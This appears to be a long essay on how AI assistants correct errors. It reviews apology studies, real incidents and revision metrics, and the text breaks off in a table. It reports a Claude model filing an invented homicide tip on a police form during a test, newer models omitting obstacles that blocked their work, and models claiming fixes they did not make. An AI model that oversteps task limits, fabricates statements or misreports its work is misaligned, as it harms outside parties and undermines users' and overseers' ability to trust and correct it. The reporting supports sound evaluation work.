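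The content of an apology still makes some difference to users. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a fictional user caught a chatbot in a mistake, then asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. A "rote" apology was just "I'm sorry", an "explanatory" one added the cause of the mistake, and an "empathic" one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused. The correction was the same in each version.

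People generally preferred explanations, but they favored empathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because of her gender, and they had no clear preference when it had invented a research paper. This may be because some explanations were more useful than others. When the chatbot got a reservation time wrong, it explained that it had overlooked a time zone difference, which could lead Alice to check her other bookings. When it invented the paper, it explained that it writes from patterns in its training data without checking them. This is true of many other answers too, so it doesn't help Alice decide which ones to doubt.

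These results show which apologies people like to read when, as in this study, Alice noticed every mistake herself, the new answer was always right, and nobody had lost anything because of the error. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the research, describes a theory by Pak and Rovira that emotional appeals without substantial information engage people less and so repair trust less well in the long term. The theory is meant to explain why earlier findings conflict, but it gives developers another reason to use the space for facts.

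### Trust that the assistant hasn't earned

Sen and Lee had planned both Drew's mistake and its correction, and Drew had learned nothing, but the correction led some participants to conclude that it learns from its mistakes. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The correction was evidence that the spinach claim was false, but not that Drew's other health advice was right.

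A correction can raise people's trust in an assistant without making it any more trustworthy. How much trust it deserves depends on how many errors it leaves uncorrected, which users can't see. Suppose one assistant makes ten errors in 100 answers and another makes 30, and each later corrects six. Users of both see six corrections and 94 answers that stand. Of those 94, four are wrong for the first assistant and 24 for the second. If users judge the assistants by how often they correct themselves, they will trust both equally.

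Even with the better assistant, users should trust an answer more after it has passed the check. A quick answer has a 10% chance of being wrong when it first appears, and about a 4% chance if it still stands after the check. Corrections should therefore make users more willing to wait for the check before acting on something important, but shouldn't make them trust unchecked answers more. Users can do this only if the assistant shows when the check has finished.

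Developers can give users better grounds for trust by publishing how often answers of a given type are still wrong after checking. With that figure, users could immediately tell the two assistants apart. They could also see whether an assistant that seems to have improved is making fewer errors or only apologizing better.

Users may become less able to judge for themselves if they leave the checking to an assistant. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real, with and without help from a chatbot, over a month. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it. When they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. Tiredness or harder items could explain some of the decline, but nothing in the study suggests that having an AI correct people's mistakes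 taught them to find mistakes on their own.

### How to word a correction

The strongest evidence is for giving the user something to replace the wrong answer, which both the research on continued influence and the ball experiment support. Laurent and colleagues also recommend repeating the correction, which makes sense for an assistant if the subject comes up again.

The correction should also identify the wrong statement, although volunteers in the smartwatch study preferred less explicit recoveries. "Correction: drive to the car wash" may leave a user wondering whether it applies to the same trip. "I told you to walk, but the car has to be there, so drive" connects the new advice to the old. However, repeating a wrong claim could mislead people who never saw it. In an experiment described by Laurent and colleagues, readers who heard about the paint and gas only in the correction referred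 to them as often as readers who had first believed the report. An assistant that finds a mistake in its hidden reasoning, before the user sees it, therefore has no reason to mention it.

When an assistant corrects an answer, the user may not notice that other advice depended on it. Suppose an assistant says that a train leaves at 6:40 and suggests a taxi at 6:00. If it later writes only that the train leaves at 6:10, the user may keep the 6:00 taxi. A better message would be "Your train leaves at 6:10, not 6:40 as I said, so you'll need a taxi at 5:30 instead of 6:00."

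The case for mentioning such consequences is mostly practical, since none of these experiments tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 1,576 parents for *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*. Some parents read a false claim that the HPV vaccine causes autoimmune disease, followed by a correction from an "AI_checker" bot. They had more accurate beliefs afterward than parents who had read nothing on the subject. But the benefit disappeared when another user replied with a related false claim, even if the bot corrected that claim too. Although the second claim was not a consequence of the first, the result shows that correcting one statement may do little good if the user also has a related false belief.

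A brief apology does no harm, and explaining the cause is worthwhile if it helps the user find other mistakes. For example, if the assistant says it misread a date as month first, the user can check the other dates in the conversation. The assistant should leave out promises it can't keep and general remarks about how language models work. It should put the correct answer before any apology so that a hurried reader sees it, though rewording the correction can't recover what the user has already lost by acting on the wrong answer.

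## Errors acted on before the correction came

Most experiments on corrections end once people state their beliefs. A few real cases show what happens when someone acts before the correction arrives. In two, a person relied on a chatbot's answer, and in a third, an AI model took the action itself.

### A refund the airline didn't offer

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. The correct rule was on another page of the website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. These facts come from *Moffatt v.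 Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Moffatt bought a ticket that day for CA$794.98, flew on November 12, and bought a ticket home on November 16 for CA$845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and spent the following months trying to get it by email. On February 8, 2023, 89 days after the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt may have heard the real rule from other employees before then.

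Air Canada had only hours to correct the answer before Moffatt bought the first ticket, but it had five days before Moffatt bought the second. When Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, the flight home was still a day away. The linked page excluded only requests made after travel, so a quick reply might still have saved half of the discount.

Before flying, Moffatt phoned the airline on November 11 to check how large the discount would be. A representative said each flight would cost about $380. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim the discount after flying, so the call confirmed that the discount existed but did not correct the mistake.

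Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal rejected a third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, because Air Canada never produced them.

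The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it made a misleading statement without taking reasonable care, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88, because the calculation contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favor.

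Moffatt got back most of the money, but only after 15 months, and he had to keep a screenshot of the chat and argue the case without a lawyer. A customer without a screenshot would have had much less evidence. The tribunal's reasoning suggests that a company can't correct a wrong answer just by linking to the right one, though the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case doesn't show how often language models make such mistakes.

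### Three months of sodium bromide

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had come to hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride), he had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then used sodium bromide, bought online, in place of salt for three months, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Too much bromide over a long period causes bromism, a form of poisoning that can bring on paranoia and hallucinations.

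The clinical report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not establish the most important facts: what the man asked ChatGPT, what it answered and whether the answer included a warning. The doctors could not verify the exchange, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account more believable but does not confirm it, because the same model can answer differently from one conversation to the next.

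It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot made an error. It may have recommended bromide as a food ingredient, which would be a serious error. Or it may have mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride in cleaning products, and the man may have made the same substitution in his food. In that case, every sentence of the answer could have been true, and the chatbot's failure was not asking what the substitute was for. Thinking longer before answering would have helped only if it had led the chatbot to identify the question's two meanings.

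The man was also in a poor position to discover the mistake. He blamed his neighbor for his symptoms and at first told the doctors that he took no medications or supplements. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which reproduces part of the clinical report, gives his blood chloride level as 126, where the normal range is 98 to 108. He had given up chloride, but laboratory equipment can register bromide as chloride. The results did not suggest bromism until the doctors learned what he had been taking (Psychiatric Times, 2025).

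The exposure therefore lasted at least three months, until doctors ended it. According to Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery*, the psychosis was of a reversible kind. But treatment could not undo the hallucinations he had already had or his involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward.

The man repeated his mistake every time he used the bromide, whereas a traveller buys a ticket once. A correction after one month would not have prevented the first dose, but it would have spared him two more months of exposure and possibly the illness. The break-even formula for quick answers assumes that the user suffers the whole loss upon acting. That is roughly right for a ticket, but it understates the value of a late correction for a diet, a medication or a savings plan.

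When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment and users should not rely on the output as their only source of information. Air Canada made a similar argument about the linked page, since both companies expected the user to check the answer elsewhere. The tribunal's decision concerned an airline describing its own rules, so it doesn't settle whether a court would accept OpenAI's argument about general health information.

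### A false tip in the police records

In the third case, no person had a chance to check anything. Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders.

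The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to open or sign in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make "destructive" submissions, but had not forbidden forms in general, according to the passages of Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A false tip deletes nothing and is free to send, so a model that took "destructive" literally could have concluded that the form was allowed. A person given the same instructions would probably have understood that inventing evidence about a murder was not allowed.

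Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its report two days later. The false statement had therefore been in the records for 72 days when Anthropic noticed it and 81 days when the police found out. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

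The tip did little harm because a spam filter blocked it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's records after Anthropic contacted them. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If a detective had read it in July, they could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is accurate for the tip, but the outcome depended on software that Anthropic neither ran nor knew about.

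This case also shows that the person who needs a correction may not be the person using the assistant. A message from Claude to the engineers running the test would not have corrected the police records. As assistants increasingly send emails, file forms and place orders, more of their mistakes will reach people who weren't in the conversation and can't ask a follow-up question.

### Whether people check before they act

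OpenAI's terms and Air Canada's defence both rely on users checking answers that matter. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) tested whether people do this when checking is easy. In the study, 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button under the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and people could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to depend on people's memory.

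Most participants either always checked other webpages or never did. For each of the six questions, the same 82 people opened at least one webpage other than an AI tool, while 63 never opened one and 54 did so for only some questions. Some of the 63 consulted another chatbot or an AI summary, or asked the original chatbot more questions, but 13% of all participants used no source beyond the answer they were given.

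People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and the estimated effect of a wrong answer on opening an ordinary webpage was close to zero. Checking depended on the person, especially on how much they trusted chatbots in general. People with more trust checked much less, and their trust helped them when the chatbot was right but hurt them when it was wrong. People also checked somewhat more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they then tended to reject its answer whether or not it was right.

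A friendly tone may have made participants more likely to accept wrong answers. About half the participants had a chatbot that wrote warmly and used emojis. For a typical participant, the researchers' estimates imply about a 35% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and 53% from the warm one. The true difference could be much smaller, and the warm chatbot did not detectably lower the number of right answers.

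Opening more ordinary webpages didn't make people more accurate either, but this may have more to do with the questions than with web search. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. A traveller who opened Air Canada's page would have found the rule stated plainly. The stakes were also low, at £0.10 a question, and people spending $800 on a ticket may check more. On the other hand, the researchers removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it probably also removed some of those who rely on chatbots most.

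Earlier experiments that Yazan and colleagues review found similar results, with some exceptions. In one by Kim and colleagues (2024), people who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked other sources less and did worse than people without AI. In another, by Kaiser and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT to choose between options visited fewer websites than people who used Google but chose equally well. Checking can also mislead people. In five experiments on false news, searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

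Developers can't count on users to catch an error before acting on it. If about a third of users never look beyond AI tools, a general reminder to check important answers will do little for the people who most need it. Telling users specifically what might be wrong would probably help more. If the chatbot had told Moffatt to confirm the refund rule before booking, he could have asked about it on the phone call that day.

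### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave, and both sets cover mistakes before and after an action. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it halfway, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It also asks for special care before destructive steps. Waiting for a person's approval takes time, but Anthropic thinks the wait is most likely to be worthwhile just before such a step.

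Under the break-even formula, an action that can't be reversed has zero chance of being corrected in time, so even a modest loss can justify a wait. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the wait, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices easy to reverse.

OpenAI took a similar approach in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company asked models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and to pause for approval when they aren't sure the user would accept the side effects. For unclear requests, models had to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking, and could often go ahead if they stated what they had assumed.

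A quick answer is safer when it states its assumptions. In "Assuming this is for cleaning, bromide can replace chloride", the first five words add almost no reading time, and they let a man who is asking about food see that the answer isn't meant for him. A stated assumption is more useful than a label such as "this answer may change" because the user can tell at once whether the assumption is false. But the model can state an assumption only if it recognizes that it is making one, and a quick answer leaves little time for that.

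Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to the standard of a good professional, who is honest about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are, and any mistakes they made. OpenAI's 2025 editions required models to report anything they might have done against the user's wishes, accidentally or not. In one example, a model deletes far more files than the user intended, then reports the command it ran and the damage.

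OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and honesty and transparency among the other four. The new version relies more on the model's judgment when its instructions don't cover a situation. The Philadelphia test shows why OpenAI might want this and why it is risky, because the list of forbidden actions had a gap that good judgment would have filled, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't fill it. Anthropic released that model before it published the constitution, so the incident is weak evidence about models trained on the current rules.

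In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

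Failing to mention a known gap makes later correction much harder. Suppose a user asks for a summary of sales in four regions, and the file for one region is missing. If the assistant mentions this, the user can find the file or allow for the gap. But if it presents the total for the other three regions as complete, the user has no reason to check it, since the figures may all be added correctly. The assistant has no new reason to check either, because it already knew the file was missing. The user may discover the problem only after ordering the wrong amount of stock.

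Instructions helped, which is encouraging because it suggests that the models can report obstacles when asked. Developers who build on the models outside Codex would have to write and test such instructions themselves.

### What to do when it is too late

Once the user has acted, the assistant's first task is to tell everyone affected. A correction can still stop a repeated action, as it could have with the bromide, or prevent a second purchase. Even when it is too late to prevent harm, the user may need the correction to claim a refund or explain the mistake to someone else. People also keep reasoning from claims they know are false, so the correction should identify the wrong statement and replace it with the right one.

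Most chat assistants can't deliver such a notice unless the user writes again, and most users don't after a first answer. A developer could send a notification for serious errors, just as Gemini already sends one when a long answer is ready. When an error affects outsiders, the company has to act, because an assistant that has sent a false tip shouldn't write to the police unsupervised to correct it. Anthropic took nine days to contact the police after finding the tip. It may have wanted to establish the facts first, but a short message on the first day would have let the police mark the record as false while the investigation continued.

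When an assistant tells someone about an error they have acted on, it should also help them repair the damage. The help they need depends on what they did. A traveller who has just booked needs to know whether the ticket can still be cancelled, by when, and where to apply. Someone who has been taking a harmful substance needs to stop, get medical help and tell the doctor exactly what they took. In the bromide case, the substance explained the blood test results, so a copy of the conversation could have led to an earlier diagnosis.

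An assistant should therefore leave the wrong answer in the conversation, clearly marked, and add the correction beside it. Deleting the answer would have deprived Moffatt of the screenshot and left the doctors in Seattle with even less information. Deletion also favors the company over users, because it makes it harder for them to show that they relied on the answer.

Help with repair may include money. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon, less than a third of what the tribunal later awarded, and Moffatt didn't accept it. An assistant can't usually promise compensation, but it can tell the user who is responsible and how to complain. It should not ask the user to fix the problem alone if its developer can fix it.

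The remaining task is to find out what else depended on the error. Within a conversation, the assistant can check its later answers and any files, calendar entries or scheduled tasks it created, and correct those that used the wrong fact. Outside the conversation, the developer can look for other people who received the same answer, because a chatbot that misstates a refund rule once has probably done so before. The *Moffatt* decision mentions Air Canada's promise to look at the chatbot's wording, but not a search for other travellers who had relied on it.

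After some of its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched transcripts for such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. In August, a fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in that set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

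It is reassuring that the search found all four known cases, but four is a small number, and a model may overlook the same things in other transcripts that it would overlook in its own. The search also covered far more than an ordinary company could afford to check over a wrong refund rule. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first scan because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed some of them. A company that has misstated a refund rule has a simpler task. It can search its chat logs for the wrong statement instead of waiting for customers to complain, and write to the people who received it while some of them can still change their plans.

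## Testing an assistant that revises its answers

Engineers who build live translation have spent years measuring systems that show text early and then rewrite it. A live captioning system translates a speech while the speaker is still talking, so it often has to start translating a sentence before the speaker finishes it. One solution is to wait. The simplest version, wait-k, reads k words of the speech before writing its first word, then alternates between reading and writing, and never changes what it has written. The alternative is re-translation, in which the system translates the sentence so far from scratch each time a new word arrives and replaces the text on the screen. Viewers see text almost at once, but some of it later changes.

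*Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods on three measures. Quality is how closely the final text matches a human translation. Lag is how far the text trails the speech, with a word counted as delivered only once it and everything before it have stopped changing. Normalized erasure is the number of words the system withdraws for each word of the final text.

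Their example is a German sentence meaning "New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer". German puts the verb "slow" at the end, so the system has to guess what the drugs do until it reaches the last word.

| Latest word heard (in English) | Text on the screen | Words withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| could | New Medicines | 0 |
| lung | New drugs may be lung | 1 |
| and | New drugs could be lung and | 3 |
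| ovarian cancer | New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer | 4 |
| slow | New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer | 5 |

The system withdrew 13 words to produce an eight-word sentence, so its normalized erasure was 13/8, or 1.625. The last step changed only "be" to "slow", but it counts as five withdrawn words because the measure counts everything from the first difference onward.

A system can do well on any one of these measures and still be useless. For example, it can avoid withdrawing any words by waiting until the speech ends, but then the captions come too late. Constant guessing puts text on screen early, but viewers can't rely on it. Arivazhagan and colleagues therefore compared quality and lag only among systems that withdrew fewer than one word for every five in the final text. Even with so few revisions, re-translation, which answers early and corrects itself, clearly beat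 wait-k and roughly matched a stronger system that learns how long to wait.

A translation system can make fewer revisions by favoring the words it has already shown and by hiding the last few words of an unfinished sentence, which are the most likely to change. In *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019), Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues used both methods on English talks translated into German. Erasure fell from 2.11 to 0.12, while the lag stayed at 4.1 seconds and quality hardly changed. An assistant could similarly show the settled part of an answer and hold back the part still in doubt. Favoring what it has already shown is riskier for an assistant, because it may keep its mistakes.

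### How translators measure revisions now

Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulstream* that commercial systems mostly re-translate, while researchers have concentrated on systems that only add words. Their software can test both kinds. The organizers of the 2026 competition at IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, adopted it as the official toolkit for live translation. Entrants had to keep the average lag under two or four seconds, depending on the category.

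Neither method is consistently better. When Gaido and colleagues ran both with a model called SeamlessM4T, the method that only adds words gave better translations with less lag. With another model, Canary, re-translation gave better results. *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) reports the opposite for Canary: a method that only adds words scored more than eight points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The result evidently depends on how well engineers build each version, which could also distort a comparison between a quick assistant and one that thinks first.

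The methods have also become less distinct. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes an entry that normally only adds words but may rewrite the last two word fragments when a mistaken full stop could end the translation early. *ReSCUE* (2026), a system that translates sign language into text, re-translates and uses both of the 2019 adjustments. Normalized erasure is still used for translation with language models, for example in *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Re-Translation* (2025).

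Measuring only the final text can hide a serious fault. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions*, trained a translation model with several rewards. When the reward gave credit for correct words as soon as they appeared, erasure rose from 1.11 to 4.51, because words the model later withdrew still earned credit. The final translations improved slightly, from 30.8 to 31.3 BLEU, so a test of those alone would have recorded an improvement.

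Wan and colleagues' own reward was

Σ Δ(t) × q(p(t)) + H × s.

Here p(t) is the opening part of draft t that every later draft keeps, q(p(t)) is the share of the reference translation it covers, Δ(t) is the time until the next draft, s is the quality of the final text, and H is the weight given to s. The reward therefore counted early text only if later drafts kept it. Erasure fell to 0.94 and final quality rose to 31.6. A developer who rewards an assistant for the speed of its first answer could cause the same fault, and could avoid it by rewarding early answers only if they turn out to be right.

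Wan and colleagues also weighted each withdrawn word by how long it had been on the screen. This comes close to measuring the exposure window.

None of these measures shows how revisions affect readers. In *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Javorský, Macháček and Bojar, 2022), 14 Czech speakers watched German recordings with live subtitles and then answered questions about them. They answered 33% of the questions correctly when the subtitles kept changing and 36% when the final wording appeared from the start, a difference that could easily be chance.

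In a smaller comparison on two videos, the steady subtitles came later than the changing ones. People who knew some German did better with early, changing subtitles (59% against 40%), and people who knew almost none did slightly better with late, steady ones (34% against 30%). Only three or four people with some German saw each version, so these figures are weak evidence. But the pattern is plausible, because someone who can follow part of the speech can check an early guess against it. An assistant's users may differ in the same way, so a test should record how much they already know about the subject.

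### Unnecessary edits in spoken dialogue

Researchers who build spoken dialogue systems have another reason to count revisions, because other parts of the system may act on the speech recognizer's early results. Baumann, Atterer and Schlangen (2009) introduced two measures for this in *Assessing and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition for Incremental Systems*.

Edit overhead is the share of edits that a perfect recognizer would not have needed. In one example, the recognizer makes 11 edits to produce three words, when three additions would have been enough, so the overhead is 8/11, or 73%. Correction time is the delay between when the right word first appears and when it stops changing. The recognizer in the example outputs the German word "zwei", changes it to "zwar" and then changes it back, so the correction time for "zwei" is above zero even though the first output was right.

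On real recordings, 90% of the edits were unnecessary. Waiting about a third of a second before passing on a change cut this to 10%. Baumann and colleagues also found that once a correct word had lasted 320 milliseconds, it had a 90% chance of staying. A designer can use such a figure to decide when a result is stable enough for an action that can't be undone. For an assistant, the equivalent would be the chance that an answer still unchanged after ten seconds of review stays unchanged to the end.

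*Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) scales both measures from 0 to 1 so that researchers can compare inputs of different lengths. Suppose an assistant suggests flu after the first of six messages, changes to pneumonia after the fourth and returns to flu after the fifth. Counting its first answer, it made three edits, and two were unnecessary, so its edit overhead is 0.67. It reached its final answer four messages after its first, out of a possible five, so its correction time is 0.8.

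These measures don't show whether revisions were right, because researchers usually compare early outputs with the system's own final output. An assistant that wrongly recommends walking to the car wash and never revises that answer would get a perfect score for edit overhead and correction time. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2023) therefore classifies each revision by its effect. An effective revision makes the output more correct, an ineffective one leaves it equally wrong and a defective one makes it worse. In one system tested in the paper, 75% to 87% of revisions were effective and 8% to 17% were defective, depending on the task. This test also used the system's final output as the standard, but the same classification works with known right answers.

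### Measures for an assistant

Counting withdrawn words would not work well for an assistant. Changing "walk" to "drive" withdraws one word but reverses the advice, while tidying the wording may withdraw fifty words and leave the advice the same. The tester should instead identify the answer in each message and mark it right or wrong.

A hypothetical assistant answers 1,000 questions, each from a different user, and gets 800 right at first. A review then corrects 80 of the 200 wrong answers but makes 40 of the 800 right ones wrong. Whatever the question, 60% of users act on the first answer before the review finishes. The rest act on the final answer.

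| Measure | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | share of first answers that are right | 80% |
| Repair rate | share of wrong first answers made right | 40% |
| Damage rate | share of right first answers made wrong | 5% |
| Final accuracy | share of answers right after the review | 84% |
| Exposure window | time from a wrong answer to its correction | needs a record of times |
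| Disclosure | share of changed answers where the assistant says that it changed its answer | needs the wording |
| Accuracy at the moment of action | share of users whose current answer is right when they act | 81.6% |

The last figure is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 84%. It is 2.4 points below the final accuracy, so 24 more users in 1,000 act on a wrong answer than if the assistant had kept its draft hidden until the review ended. This is a net figure. Of the 80 users whose answers the review repairs, 48 have already acted on the wrong one. Of the 40 whose right answers it breaks, 24 have already acted on the right one and so escape the new mistake, unless they later read the false correction and undo what they did.

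The calculation also assumes that users are equally quick to act on every question. Suppose that 90% of the users with repairable answers act at once, perhaps because the questions look easy, as the car wash question does. Only eight repairs then arrive in time, while 16 right answers still become wrong before their users act. Accuracy at the moment of action falls to 79.2%, lower than with no review. If only 20% of those users act at once, it rises to 84.8%, slightly better than if the assistant had held every answer back. A tester therefore has to record which answer each user had when they acted, because multiplying average rates together could give the wrong ranking.

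The 120 wrong answers that the review misses have no correction to end their exposure windows, so an average over corrected answers leaves them out. An assistant that quickly fixed ten obvious mistakes and left the other 190 would do very well on that average. The share of wrong answers still uncorrected after ten seconds, a minute and a day is more informative. In the example, that share cannot fall below 60%. The window should close when the user sees the correction or, with a voice assistant, when the device has played it.

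### Why before-and-after totals are not enough

The first four measures in the table are related by

final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × repair rate − a × damage rate,

where a is first-answer accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses this relation to show when a review is worthwhile. Accuracy rises only if the repair rate is greater than the damage rate multiplied by a / (1 − a). At 80% first-answer accuracy the multiplier is 4, so a review that breaks 5% of right answers has to repair more than 20% of wrong ones. At 95% the multiplier is 19, and the same review would have to repair more than 95%. If the invented assistant improved to 95% and its review kept the same two rates, the review would repair 20 answers in 1,000 and break about 48. A developer who improves the first answer therefore has to test the review again.

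Published totals often don't show how many answers a review corrected and how many it made wrong. In the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. Reitich points out that it could have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected all nine of its original errors. These are very different results, and distinguishing them requires a record of each question before and after the review.

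*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports how many answers were corrected and how many were spoiled by review for some of the 29 models in the study. Two models had almost the same total before and after reviewing their answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both times because no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 25.5 points but spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, so its users would have received many false corrections despite the higher total. Overall, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

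Testers also need to check what a published percentage is a share of. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that self-correction generally raised accuracy. Models changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and on up to 13.25% of all questions in harder tests. If a model had first got 40% of a hard test right, 13.25% of all questions would be about a third of its right answers.

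*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that with one correction method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of its right ones. With another, it repaired 47.1% and damaged 4.5%. By Reitich's rule, the first method would help only if first-answer accuracy was below about 84%, and the second only if it was below about 91%. These limits are rough because the rates come from difficult questions and would probably differ on easy ones.

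A review can also replace one wrong answer with another. This doesn't affect accuracy, but the user has to read a correction and may act a second time without benefit. Lachenmaier and colleagues counted such cases separately. When a user suggested the answer 36 to problems that had no solution, Claude replaced 38.6% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones.

### Whether the assistant says that it changed its answer

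To test whether an assistant discloses its corrections, a tester has to read its replies as well as mark its answers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a reply explicitly identifies the earlier claim as wrong. The model's judgments agreed closely with those of a second, independent judge. For an assistant that revises its answers, the judge should also check that the reply gives the new answer.

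An assistant that admits a mistake hasn't necessarily fixed it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledged a user's correction with how often they acted on it. On coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work in 86.4% of cases, so in at least 7% of cases they acknowledged the correction and left the code unchanged. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% of corrections and revised their work in 94.3% of cases, so in at least 10% of cases they revised it without acknowledging the correction.

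Both failures can mislead the user. Someone who reads "you're right, I've fixed that" may run the faulty code without checking it, and someone who gets a silently revised document may not realize that an earlier copy is wrong. A test should therefore report the rate of each failure separately, because an average would hide the difference between them.

### What existing tests leave out

Most benchmarks mark only the last answer, so an assistant that was right throughout gets the same score as one that was wrong until the end. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) describes a better record for conversations about images. A judge model lists every turn in which the assistant proposes an answer and marks each proposal right or wrong. Researchers can then see when the right answer first appeared and whether the assistant later abandoned it. If testers also recorded when each message was sent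 and when the user acted, they could measure how often the assistant's latest answer was right at the moment the user acted.

Existing tests cover the other measures in pieces.

| Test | What it covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
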